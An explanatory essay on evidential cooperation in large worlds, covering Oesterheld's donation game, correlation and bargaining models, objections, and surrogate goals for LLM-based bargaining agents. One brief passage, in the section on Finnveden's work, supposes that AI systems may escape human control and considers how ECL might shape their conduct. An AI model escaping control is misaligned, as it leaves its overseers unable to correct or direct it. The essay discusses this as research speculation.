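Most cases that divide FDT from its rivals are contrived, since few people will ever meet an exact twin or a near-perfect predictor. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argued that cooperation between similar reasoners still matters in practice because the universe probably contains a vast number of agents who reason as we do. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and CLR now calls it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

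### The donation game

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from one that Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983. A game master writes to 20 people who cannot communicate with one another. Each must reply "C" to cooperate or "D" to defect. Cooperating earns each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting earns the player $5. The players care only about their own money. The game master tells them that they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

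| Your choice | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| Defect | $43 | $5 |

You get $5 more by defecting, however many of the others cooperate, so a causal decision theorist defects. If everyone defects, they each get $5 instead of the $38 they would have gotten if everyone had cooperated.

If the other players were exact copies of you in exactly the same circumstances, they would do whatever you did, and you would in effect be choosing between $38 and $5. Players who are merely similar might not all choose alike. Let *p* be the probability that each of the others cooperates if you do, and *q* the probability that each cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is then worth 38*p* dollars and defecting 38*q* + 5, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates when

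p − q > 5/38 ≈ 13%

The players can therefore be quite unlike one another. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 40%, cooperating is worth $22.80 and defecting $20.20.

Hofstadter's argument for superrationality relied on shared rationality. If the problem has one rational answer and all the players are rational, they will all reach it, so each player need only compare the outcomes in which everyone answers alike. He thought rational players would work out their reply, as schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13, rather than choose it. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because outside a thought experiment usually no one can guarantee that everyone is rational. In both arguments, your cooperation is evidence that others cooperate but does not cause them to.

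When Hofstadter ran his game with friends and colleagues, he expected most of them to cooperate, but the early replies strongly favoured defection. Some of those who cooperated had unrelated reasons, such as not wanting a magazine to report that they had defected. One player, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he inferred that a third of the players would cooperate, and calculated that defecting would then pay him about three times as much as cooperating. He used his similarity to the others to predict their choices, but treated that prediction as fixed when he compared his own options.

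Even the decisions of people picked for their rationality may therefore correlate only weakly. Oesterheld does not expect superrationality to matter much between people on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide.

### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with distant agents can be set out as follows:

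1. The universe is very large and contains many agents whom we can never affect or observe.
2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do but have different values.
3. Our decision whether to help other agents' values is therefore evidence about whether those agents will help ours.
4. Many of these agents care about what happens in distant places, and they can sometimes do a lot for one another's values at little cost to their own.
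5. So we can expect our own values to do better if we help theirs whenever the benefit is large enough compared with the cost.

For the first premise, Oesterheld counts anything that contains enough agents as a "multiverse", including a single universe that is infinite in space. In 2003 the physicist Max Tegmark called an infinite universe the simplest and most popular cosmological model. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would also be enough, and informal polls have found between 10% and 50% of physicists supporting it. Oesterheld adds that someone who gives a large universe only a 50% probability should still mostly plan for it, because her decision is correlated with those of more agents there, so more depends on it. This argument doesn't work for all values. Someone who wants to raise average welfare may have more influence in a small universe, where each individual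 makes up more of the average.

The second premise relies on the idea that a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue her goals, not which goals to have. Oesterheld imagines a donation game between 20 sadists in which the prizes are hours spent torturing someone. If their decisions are similar enough, each sadist should cooperate to get more hours, even though it would be morally better if they all defected. He also gives the real example of Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have very different values. If everyone who reasoned as we do also shared our values, they would promote those values anyway, and there would be little to gain from a compromise.

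To illustrate the fourth premise, Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by her standards, or create a happy society that produces art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world that is full of art but contains a great deal of suffering, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can expect that if she gives up a little of what she wants, she will get much more of it in the other's world.

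Nothing passes between the two worlds, so each agent has to promote the other's values in her own world. Someone who only wanted more money for herself would gain nothing from this. A participant must care about the state of the world, including parts she will never see, and others must be able to find out roughly what she values. Oesterheld thinks most people meet the first requirement at least in part, since even those who believe in strict moral rules usually also care about consequences.

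### When helping pays

To compare the benefits with the costs, Oesterheld supposes that *n* agents face the same choice and will all decide alike. Each can produce an amount *b*ᵤ of what she herself values, or an amount *b*ₒ of what each of *k* randomly chosen agents in the group values. If they all serve their own values, each gets *b*ᵤ. If they all help, any given agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being among the beneficiaries of each of the *n* helpers, so she can expect

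n × (k/n) × bₒ = k × bₒ

Helping is therefore better when

k × bₒ > bᵤ

If each agent can help only one other, *k* is 1, and she should help whenever she can do more for the other agent's values than for her own, regardless of the number of agents, *n*. In effect, she gives the values of everyone whose decisions match hers the same weight as her own.

Agents who never cooperate don't change the inequality either, since *k* counts only beneficiaries in the correlated group. But they can make *k* smaller if an agent can't tell who is in the group. If only one in 10,000 of those she helps belongs to it, *k* is a ten-thousandth of the number she helps.

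Real correlations are not perfect. For two agents who can each help the other, Oesterheld derives the condition

bₒ > bᵤ / [P(C | C) − P(C | D)]

Here P(C | C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if you do, and P(C | D) is the probability that she cooperates if you defect. If each agent is 80% likely to do what the other does, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. The same formula gives the 13% threshold in the donation game, where the benefit is $38 and the cost is $5.

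These calculations assume that everyone faces the same choice. For unequal agents, Oesterheld proposes a weighted compromise between their values, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats choosing a compromise as a bargaining problem.

### Many weak correlations

Most distant agents are presumably much less similar to us than the players in these examples are to one another. Oesterheld replies that there are so many distant agents that weak correlations may be enough. He supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all, and that the remaining 0.01% number a billion. If our cooperation makes each of those billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

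Oesterheld argues that a large benefit is likely here, so the argument does not multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit, a kind of reasoning that can seem to justify almost anything. Suppose a box contains a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains about 1,000 blue ones. The same applies to distant agents as long as their decisions are mostly independent of one another. If one hidden factor determined whether all of them correlated with us or none did, the argument would depend on a small chance of a large effect.

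In a donation game with a billion other players, ten million extra cooperators would each send you $2, so you would gain $20 million by giving up $5. But in that game, every cooperator benefits every other player. If each of the ten million could help only one randomly chosen agent out of the billion, you would have about a 1% chance of being helped, so the help would have to be worth 100 times what you gave up. A large universe therefore makes up for weak correlations only if one act can benefit many agents at once. This could be true if many of them share the same values, since relieving suffering in one place serves everyone anywhere who wants less suffering.

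### The devious postal worker

The argument also depends on your not already knowing what the other agents will do. Oesterheld shows this with a variation on the donation game that he calls the Devious postal worker. You write "C" on a postcard and take it to the post office. The clerk has spent years betting on players' replies and predicts them almost perfectly, even though he now tells every player his predictions before they commit. He says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back your card so you can change your answer.

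You now have much better evidence about what the others will do than your own choice provides. Whatever you do, you expect one of them to cooperate, so you expect to get $2 if you cooperate and $7 if you defect. An evidential decision theorist therefore defects, as a causal one would. Most of the other players defect because they have heard similar predictions and reasoned in the same way. You should defect even if the clerk says that all the others will cooperate, because you would get $43 instead of $38.

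Each player would be glad to have the clerk's information if nobody else did, but they all do worse when everyone has it. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase from the writer Paul Almond.

Before she hears the prediction, an updateless agent compares the policy of cooperating whatever the clerk says with the policy of defecting. If similar players adopt the same policy she does, she can expect about $38 from cooperating and $5 from defecting. She therefore cooperates even after the clerk gives her bad news, for the same reason she pays in counterfactual mugging. Oesterheld thinks anyone who had reasoned correctly about decision theory all along would cooperate here without having made a specific commitment beforehand.

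The earlier objections to updatelessness, including MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, apply here too. The basic case for ECL does not require an answer to them, because nobody knows how distant civilisations act. But if our descendants could predict those civilisations well, they might have no reason to cooperate unless they were updateless.

### What ECL owes to MIRI and to others

Oesterheld does not base ECL on a single decision theory. He writes that superrationality "works in most" non-causal theories, and he lists EDT, the three theories from the MIRI line and Spohn's revision of CDT among them. Most of the argument comes from older sources.

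Hofstadter supplied the name and the form of the game, but the philosophers Lawrence Davis and Terence Horgan had already discussed the basic argument in 1977 and 1981. EDT supports it directly, since an evidential decision theorist counts her choice as evidence about other people's. Oesterheld names Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) as the most thorough earlier treatment and says it strongly influenced his chapter on superrationality. Drescher had pointed out that this kind of cooperation doesn't require the agents you help to be the ones who help you. His book also discusses the many-worlds interpretation, but he did not combine the two subjects. Almond and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had briefly discussed cooperation with distant civilisations. Oesterheld's main contribution was to develop the idea systematically, which he began after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision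 theory and the multiverse.

Updatelessness is the idea Oesterheld most clearly takes from MIRI's research. Its name and his main example come from work on UDT, though he defends it with an argument about precommitment that he also finds in Meacham. MIRI's researchers also influenced how he describes the connection between agents. He suggests that logic, rather than a common cause, may link the decisions of two similar reasoners. He uses this to answer the objection that someone who reasons from correlations must also refuse to chew gum in Yudkowsky's story about throat abscesses. The gum-chewer's gene influences her behaviour, whereas two agents running the same algorithm reach the same answer because of what the algorithm is. TDT treats the two kinds of correlation differently, but Oesterheld does not need TDT to answer the objection, because he thinks the tickle defence may lead an evidential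 decision theorist to chew gum too.

ECL needs a non-causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist would commit to cooperating with future copies of herself, but her commitments cannot affect distant agents. Oesterheld makes a partial exception for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which a weaker version of the argument could apply even to a causal decision theorist.

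ECL also differs from "acausal trade", which people in the same circles had discussed informally. In acausal trade, two agents each have a model of the other, perhaps from knowing the other's source code, and each cooperates only if the other does. They risk an endless loop in which each has to work out the other's decision before making its own. Superrational agents avoid this by treating their own decisions as evidence about each other's. Oesterheld therefore thinks humans can use superrationality, while writers usually discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent machines.

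### Which distant agents count

ECL may work under both EDT and FDT, but different agents count under each theory. An agent counts under EDT if your choice changes how likely you think she is to cooperate, and under FDT only if her choice depends on the output of your decision function.

Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that this dependence breaks down easily. Real agents lack the time and computing power to follow an ideal theory exactly, so they approximate it. Two agents will almost never use the same approximation, so strictly speaking they run different algorithms. In FDT's graph, arrows run from the ideal theory to each approximation, but not between the approximations. When an FDT agent imagines her own approximation giving a different output, she therefore holds the other agent's output fixed, and she defects. An EDT agent cooperates if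 the approximations are similar enough for her choice to be good evidence about the other agent's.

Levinstein and Soares wrote that an FDT agent's twin would match her choice because the twin runs "(a close approximation of)" her algorithm. Kollin objects that they never explain why a close approximation is enough. An FDT agent could cooperate if she thought the two algorithms might be identical, but Kollin thinks this is too unlikely because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.

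A commenter replied that Kollin takes the rules for drawing these graphs too seriously. On this view, the nodes for algorithms are practical tools for modelling the effects of a decision, so an agent may draw them whichever way works. Yudkowsky and Soares also allowed dependence to be imperfect. But they gave no rule for when two different algorithms are close enough, so FDT does not settle whether Kollin is right.

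Differences in values create another difficulty. For the argument to work under FDT, the agent who wants less suffering and the agent who wants more art must be computing the same function. If their goals are part of the function, they are computing different functions. If their goals are inputs, they are computing the same function on different inputs, and changing its output on one input need not change its output on the other. Schwarz had raised this question about FDT in general. An agent who chooses a whole policy can partly avoid the problem by adopting a rule such as "help the others, whichever values I turn out to have". Kollin suggests a similar solution for games whose players have different roles, but thinks that imperfect approximation still makes cooperation harder.

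FDT sometimes counts agents that EDT does not. In the Devious postal worker case, an exact twin who has heard the same prediction no longer counts for an ordinary EDT agent, because her own choice is no longer evidence about the twin's. The twin still counts for an FDT agent, who does not use the prediction to rule out outcomes. Kollin prefers updateless EDT, which lets an agent cooperate with merely similar agents and can preserve her reason to do so after she learns about them.

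Even under EDT, an agent's cooperation is evidence that another agent will cooperate only if the other is deciding for similar reasons. Oesterheld points out that someone who bandages her arm to stop it bleeding should not conclude that people everywhere are bandaging things. Likewise, someone who cooperates because she accepts superrationality learns nothing about people who have never heard of it or who find it ridiculous. This also explains why a player named Dennis can't get everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He favours the rule because it benefits him. A similar player named Dana would have the same kind of reason to exempt herself, so his choice is evidence that others will make exceptions for themselves too.

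### Could the correlation be negative?

If some distant agents tend to do the opposite of what we do, our cooperation would make it more likely that they defect. Oesterheld thinks such agents are probably rare. Suppose you believe that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. You would raise your estimate a little, whereas you would have to lower it if agents' choices were negatively correlated. A few agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many of them.

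An agent might try to exploit the others by making herself always do the opposite of what they do, hoping to defect while they cooperate. She would then have to find out what they had decided, and would have to cooperate if they defected. If her choices were unrelated to theirs, she would gain nothing from the change, because she could defect without it. If her choices were positively correlated with theirs, her decision to change would be evidence that they were changing too.

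There is also a mathematical limit on negative correlation. Two agents can always do the opposite of each other, but three can't, because if A always differs from B and B always differs from C, then A always matches C. For larger groups, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Each agent's choice then has a variance of at most 1/4. Let *v* be the average variance and *c* the average covariance between pairs of agents, which is positive when they tend to choose alike and negative when they tend to differ. The variance of the total number of cooperators is n*v* + n(n − 1)*c*. It can't be negative, so

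c ≥ −v/(n − 1) ≥ −1/[4(n − 1)]

With a billion agents, the average covariance can't be lower than about −0.00000000025, but it can be as high as 0.25. For n agents, an average agent's covariances with all the others add up to between −1/4 and (n − 1)/4. So if you are unsure of the sign, most of your possible influence is positive. Oesterheld concedes that the strength of this argument depends on how probable you think the various correlations are. The limit also applies only to averages, so you could still be an unusual agent whose choices are negatively correlated with everyone else's.

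### Do we correlate only with people who share our values?

A more serious worry is that our choices may be evidence only about near copies of us. Near copies would mostly share our values, so we would have little reason to compromise with them. Oesterheld replies that very different minds can use the same decision theory. Two followers of EDT can have any values and can estimate probabilities differently. He admits that there is no agreed method for working out how strongly two agents' decisions correlate, so he doubts the objection but does not claim to have refuted it.

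DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not, and doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do. This objection does not require us to correlate only with near copies.

A simple model shows why this would matter. Suppose there are equally large groups of agents with your values and with some other set of values. Anyone who cooperates gives up *b*ᵤ by her own standards to produce *b*ₒ by the standards of the other group. Your cooperation makes each agent in your group more likely to cooperate by an amount *s*, and each agent in the other group more likely to cooperate by an amount *d*. When members of your group cooperate, they stop promoting your values, so this counts as a cost to you. If the groups are very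 large, the cost of your own act is negligible beside the effects on everyone else, and cooperating is better only when

bₒ / bᵤ > s / d

If your choice is ten times better evidence about agents who share your values than about the others, you should cooperate only if your help is worth more than ten times what you give up to provide it. In the example of the two agents who care about suffering and art, the help is worth 100 times what each gives up, so they should still cooperate. But many real opportunities would offer much less. Adding a billion agents to each group would not change the threshold, because the size of the groups cancels out.

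## How much to cooperate, and with whom

In the donation game, all the players have the same two options, so each can expect similar players to do what she does. Distant civilisations differ in their values and resources, so it is less clear what "doing the same" would mean for them. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with a problem about sharing cake.

Three players reason alike but cannot communicate. Each may send pieces of cake to the others once, all at the same time, and cares only about the cake she eats. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes them equally. The table gives each player one point for a cake of the flavour she likes less and scores the other flavour in proportion.

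| Player | Owns at the start | Points if all keep their cake | Points under plan A | Points under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under plan A, which is Oesterheld's, player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. Under plan B, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, and players 1 and 3 get two vanilla cakes each. Both plans, and infinitely many others, are better for everyone than keeping their own cakes. An evidential decision theorist in player 1's position needs to know how much vanilla to expect if she sends her strawberry cake to player 2. She can't work this out from knowing that player 2 thinks as she does, because player 2 has no strawberry cake to send and could respond in many ways.

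### A shared utility function

Oesterheld's answer is that the players should stop looking for matching acts and adopt a common goal. Each does her part in whatever plan maximises a compromise utility function:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the players' own utility functions and the λs are weights. The reason for using a sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the compromise satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility and ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every player does. Then it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the players' utility functions with no negative weights.

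Adding up the agents' utilities is also convenient when they can't coordinate. If each agent's utility is the sum of what she gets from each part of the universe, the compromise can be divided the same way, so everyone can maximise it locally without knowing what the others are doing. This doesn't work for some values. For example, someone who wants a theorem proved at least once, anywhere, gains nothing from a second proof, so whether you should help her depends on whether someone else has already proved it.

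Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights, so an agent could even put all the weight on herself. Oesterheld argued informally that everyone should use the same impartial weights, and Treutlein later proved a version of this for values that add up across places. If all agents maximise the same sum with positive weights, no other plan would be better for some of them and worse for none. If their weights differ, and each can trade off one set of values against another smoothly, they miss some mutual gains. Suppose two agents each count their own utility three times as heavily as the other's. Each stops helping when giving up one more unit would bring the other only three. If both gave up a little more, each would lose one unit for every three she received.

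Setting the common weights is harder. Adding up utilities doesn't work, because a utility function has no natural scale. Player 2's preferences are the same whether a strawberry cake is worth 4 points to her and a vanilla cake 1, or 400 and 100, but the larger numbers would give her far more influence. One remedy is to rescale everyone's utility from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would devote half her resources to his wishes and get little back.

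Another remedy is to give everyone's utility the same variance, which under certain assumptions gives the players equal voting power. Oesterheld considered this promising, but Treutlein shows that it can leave a player worse off than no compromise would. In his extreme example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to bring player 2 a gain of 3, while player 2 can do nothing for player 1, so no agreement could benefit player 1. Their utilities already have equal variance, so under the compromise player 1 makes the sacrifice and gets nothing in return.

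Oesterheld prefers the criterion that everyone should gain equally from the compromise. He admits that this leaves several things unclear, including what to compare the compromise with and whether common values should count for more. He also concedes that no fixed weights reliably benefit everyone in the cake problem. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to the player with the highest weighted value for it, and does the same with the vanilla, so at least one of the three players gets nothing unless weighted values tie exactly, in which case the sum doesn't determine who gets the cake.

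The right weights may also depend on when the agents choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents, one of whom values a strawberry cake at 2 points and a vanilla cake at 1, while the other has the reverse preference. Tomorrow each will control a machine that makes only one flavour, and can send either one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If each flavour is equally likely, agreeing today to send every cake to whoever likes it more is worth 2.2 points on average to each agent. Always sending cake to each other is worth 1.8, and always keeping it is worth 1.5. But once they learn that both machines make vanilla, the strawberry-lover gets nothing from the agreement to send cakes to whoever likes them more.

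Oesterheld thinks agents should commit before they learn such things. Gloor (2018), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, is sceptical, because people usually have some idea of whether such a commitment would benefit their own values. Someone who commits because she expects to gain has little reason to think that those who expect to lose will commit too.

### Bargaining without meeting

In the bargaining model Treutlein began in 2018, the agents do not bargain with each other. He chooses an outcome directly rather than fixing weights first. His leading candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

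In the cake problem, this means maximising (u₁ − 3) × (u₂ − 3) × (u₃ − 1). Player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2, and player 3 sends two thirds of hers. Player 2 divides her three vanilla cakes between them, with slightly more than half going to player 3. The players end up with about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9 points, so all three gain. Changing the scale of a player's utility doesn't change the solution, because it multiplies every possible product by the same factor.

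Treutlein argues that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. The solution follows from a short list of plausible axioms, and several models of real negotiation lead to it. He also found more than ten times as many papers about it as about its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he acknowledges that Nash's fame may explain this. The number of papers on Earth is weak evidence about what distant civilisations would find obvious, but a rule as simple as multiplying the gains is at least a reasonable guess.

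The agents in ECL also don't know who the others are. In Treutlein's full model, each of *n* civilisations has a type, *t*, which covers both its values and what it can do for other values. Under a given plan, a civilisation of type *t* expects utility of

EU(t) = v(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × v(t′, t)

The sum runs over all types *t′*. P(t′ | t) is the probability a civilisation of type *t* assigns to any other civilisation being of type *t′*, and v(t′, t) is how much a civilisation of type *t′* does for the values of type *t*. When *n* is large, what a civilisation does for itself hardly matters to the total.

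To see why, suppose there are two equally likely types of civilisation, and all civilisations choose alike. Each can produce 2 units for each type, or 3 for its own type and none for the other. With only one other civilisation, sharing is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and selfishness is worth 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. With ten others, sharing is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and selfishness is worth 3 + ½ × 10 × 3 = 18.

The probabilities matter more than the numbers. Treutlein calculates how much two types gain from the Nash solution when each thinks most other civilisations share its values. In one version, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, and in the other with their logarithm. The table applies his formulas, assuming a stock of a billion units in the logarithmic case.

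| Probability that another civilisation shares your values | Gain from trade, square root | Gain from trade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

Treutlein also shows that doubting whether another agent decides as you do has the same effect as doubting whether it exists. The table therefore shows roughly how much DiGiovanni's objection that agents may correlate mostly with those who share their values matters. If agents who share your values carry nine times the weight of the others, the gains nearly vanish in the square-root case but remain noticeable in the logarithmic one.

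### Dependency equilibria

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. In Treutlein's model, every civilisation in a Nash equilibrium pursues only its own values. He therefore uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which one player's choice can be evidence about another's.

A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for all the combinations of choices that the players might make. It must satisfy the following condition for every player *i*, every act *a* that she might actually choose and every alternative *b*:

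E[uᵢ | a] ≥ E[uᵢ | b]

Learning that she had done *a* must be at least as good news for her as learning that she had done *b*. If she is certain not to do *b*, probabilities conditional on *b* are undefined. The definition avoids this problem by giving every act a small probability and letting the probabilities of the unwanted acts shrink towards zero.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, however small ε is. As ε approaches zero, the probability that both cooperate approaches 1, so certain mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain $1,000 by defecting while the other still cooperated.

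Treutlein generalises a theorem of Spohn's to show that any plan at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore one if everyone would pursue her own values without an agreement. The proof assigns each player the belief that if she departed from the plan, the others would go back to pursuing their own values. The theorem shows that such beliefs are consistent, but not that anyone should hold them. It also applies to so many plans that it can't help an agent choose between them. Treutlein lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash solution, others probably will too".

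His proofs assume finitely many agents with a common prior about what types exist. Most of the proofs also assume that utilities add up across places. He calls the common prior unrealistic for humans and is unsure how much of ECL would hold without it.

Some agents might also do better by leaving the compromise. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without cooperation, and the Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. But the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, since the third has little to offer them. Treutlein proves that when utilities are additive, there is always an arrangement that no group would want to leave, provided the remaining players respond with whichever efficient compromise among themselves helps the departing group least. Such an arrangement may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

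The Nash solution also depends on what would happen without an agreement. If players could start from their most effective threats, one of them might end up with 2.75, less than the 3 she would have had if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein suspects that threats matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but leaves the question open.

### From particular acts to general resolutions

A person deciding how to spend her career cannot calculate a Nash solution for the universe. Finnveden (2023), in *Asymmetric ECL*, suggests that agents in different situations can still make matching decisions if the decisions are abstract enough. For example, an agent who has only vanilla cake has no obvious counterpart to another agent's decision to send a strawberry cake, but both can resolve to be more inclined to help other value systems, or to avoid doing them serious harm. They can all gain if everyone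 keeps such resolutions.

Gloor had proposed similar rules of thumb in 2018 and warned that people might misjudge which rule they were following. He imagines two groups, one with goals that many others share and one with goals that are hard to promote. Members of the first group might adopt the rule "support whatever benefits the most value systems", partly because it suits them. They would be wrong to expect the other group to adopt it for the same reason. Gloor calls this mistake "superrationalizing". It is hard to guard against because the rule that counts is the one that actually guides a person's behaviour, and she may not know which one that is.

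In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden (2023) applies the idea to people who want to improve the very long-term future. Some mainly hope to create good things, and others mainly hope to prevent suffering. Each group could help the other, expecting that distant people are doing the same. How much they should help depends on how much evidence a person's choice gives about the choices of people with the other group's values, compared with the choices of people who share her own.

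Finnveden sees a case for treating the two as equal, since the argument for cooperation is much the same whichever values one starts from. But her choice may be the strongest evidence about people who are especially similar to her, and shared values may be part of that similarity. On balance, he concludes that her choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people with the other values, so she should care at least 10% as much about those values as about her own. This figure is a judgment, but it is more favourable to ECL than DiGiovanni's view seems to be.

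Finnveden's conclusions about AI are more tentative. If future AI systems share human aims, most decisions about ECL can wait, although people might do lasting damage by making rash commitments or by learning too much too early. If AI systems escape human control, ECL might still give them a reason to treat other civilisations well. Finnveden estimates that ECL could make it about 1.5 to 10 times more valuable to influence how such systems treat alien civilisations. He is much less sure whether people should try to benefit distant AI systems with alien goals, because human choices may be poor evidence about what those systems would do.

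### Three objections

ECL has little to offer someone who is certain that CDT is correct. ECL's supporters reply that few people should be so certain, and that someone who gives EDT even a modest probability may have reason to follow it because so much more is at stake if it is true. This second reply, an application of the "Evidentialist's Wager", is less persuasive for someone who is almost sure of CDT, since she would be letting a theory she finds very implausible guide her decisions.

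Gloor adds a reason to doubt that the stakes are so lopsided. Cooperating with more kinds of agents brings more potential helpers, but each has to divide its attention among more value systems. He thinks the gains come from finding good trades, not from the number of participants.

We also know almost nothing about what distant agents value. Gloor proposes starting with the values we can observe on Earth, then adjusting for how common each would be without accidents of history. Finnveden similarly points out that human values are at least examples of what evolved minds can come to care about. For more exotic values, ECL's supporters mostly recommend leaving the details to better-informed successors and doing things that many value systems would welcome. This advice is sensible, but it means the argument gives little specific guidance now.

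It may not even be clear whom to help. Suppose that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's and Charlie's about Alice's, but not the other way round. The rule that benefits Alice is "help whoever influences me", because her adopting it is evidence that Bob adopts it too, and Bob would then help her. Under this rule Alice helps Charlie, although she might have thought that she should help Bob, since he is the one she influences.

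The third objection is that if the universe contains infinitely many copies of you, cooperation seems to achieve nothing, because gaining $1 in each place and gaining $10 in each place add up to the same infinite total. Supporters reply that anyone who cares about total value in an infinite universe faces this problem, whether or not they accept ECL. Some methods of comparing infinite worlds, such as comparing totals across ever larger regions, do rank the $10 above the $1, though none is fully satisfactory.

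That reply is partly right, but ECL is more vulnerable than most practical proposals because it requires a very large universe. A supporter could assume instead that the universe is vast but finite. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and worries more that there might be as many value systems as agents. Agents with any given value system would then be so rare that what a civilisation does for itself would no longer be negligible compared with what others do for it.

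### Advice and present standing

Oesterheld's paper recommends encouraging ordinary cooperation, moral reflection and respect for a variety of values, and making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory. One of its rules is that when equal numbers of cooperators support opposite sides of an issue, neither side should put resources into it. Gloor suggests setting aside an hour a month to think about how to benefit a randomly chosen value system. He adds that the simplest rule, to help others when you give up little by doing so and avoid hurting them for small gains, is good advice even for people who reject ECL.

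Work on the subject has continued on a small scale. Chi Nguyen and William Aldred's introduction, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), still recommends Oesterheld's paper as the best resource. DiGiovanni's critical post followed in 2025.

CLR does not say why ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. It includes DiGiovanni's post in its list of ECL research, but does not present his argument as the reason.

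## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Besides ECL, which concerns agents who can never meet, CLR studies agents who can meet and may threaten one another. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others threaten it instead of what the principal values. The goal can be arbitrary, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

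### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice, a rival, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for such a threat by telling his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

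Suppose Bob would lose $300 by leaving the market, Alice would gain $300 if he left, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice gets | Bob gets | The agent acts as if Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | $300 | −$300 | −$300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $100 | −$100 | $0 | −$1,000 |

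Suppose the agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time. On average, threatening to advertise is worth 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 to Alice and costs Bob 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $580. Threatening to burn money is also worth $140 to Alice, but it costs Bob only 0.6 × $300 = $180. He still loses the market just as often, but he saves $400 because a threat that Alice carries out no longer hurts him.

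For this to work, burning the money must not harm Bob or cost Alice more than the advertisements would. The agent must also give in to both threats equally often. If it gave in less often to the threat of burning money, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. If it gave in more often, Bob would lose the market more often than before.

Alice must believe all this too. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the surrogate goal is a sham and that the agent would ignore a threat to burn money. She expects the agent to give in to that threat 54% of the time, so it is worth 0.54 × $300 − 0.46 × $100 = $116 to her, and she prefers to threaten advertisements. Bob could make up for her doubt by having his agent respond to a threat to burn $47 as it would to a threat to run $100 of advertisements. The threat to burn $47 is worth slightly more than $140 to her.

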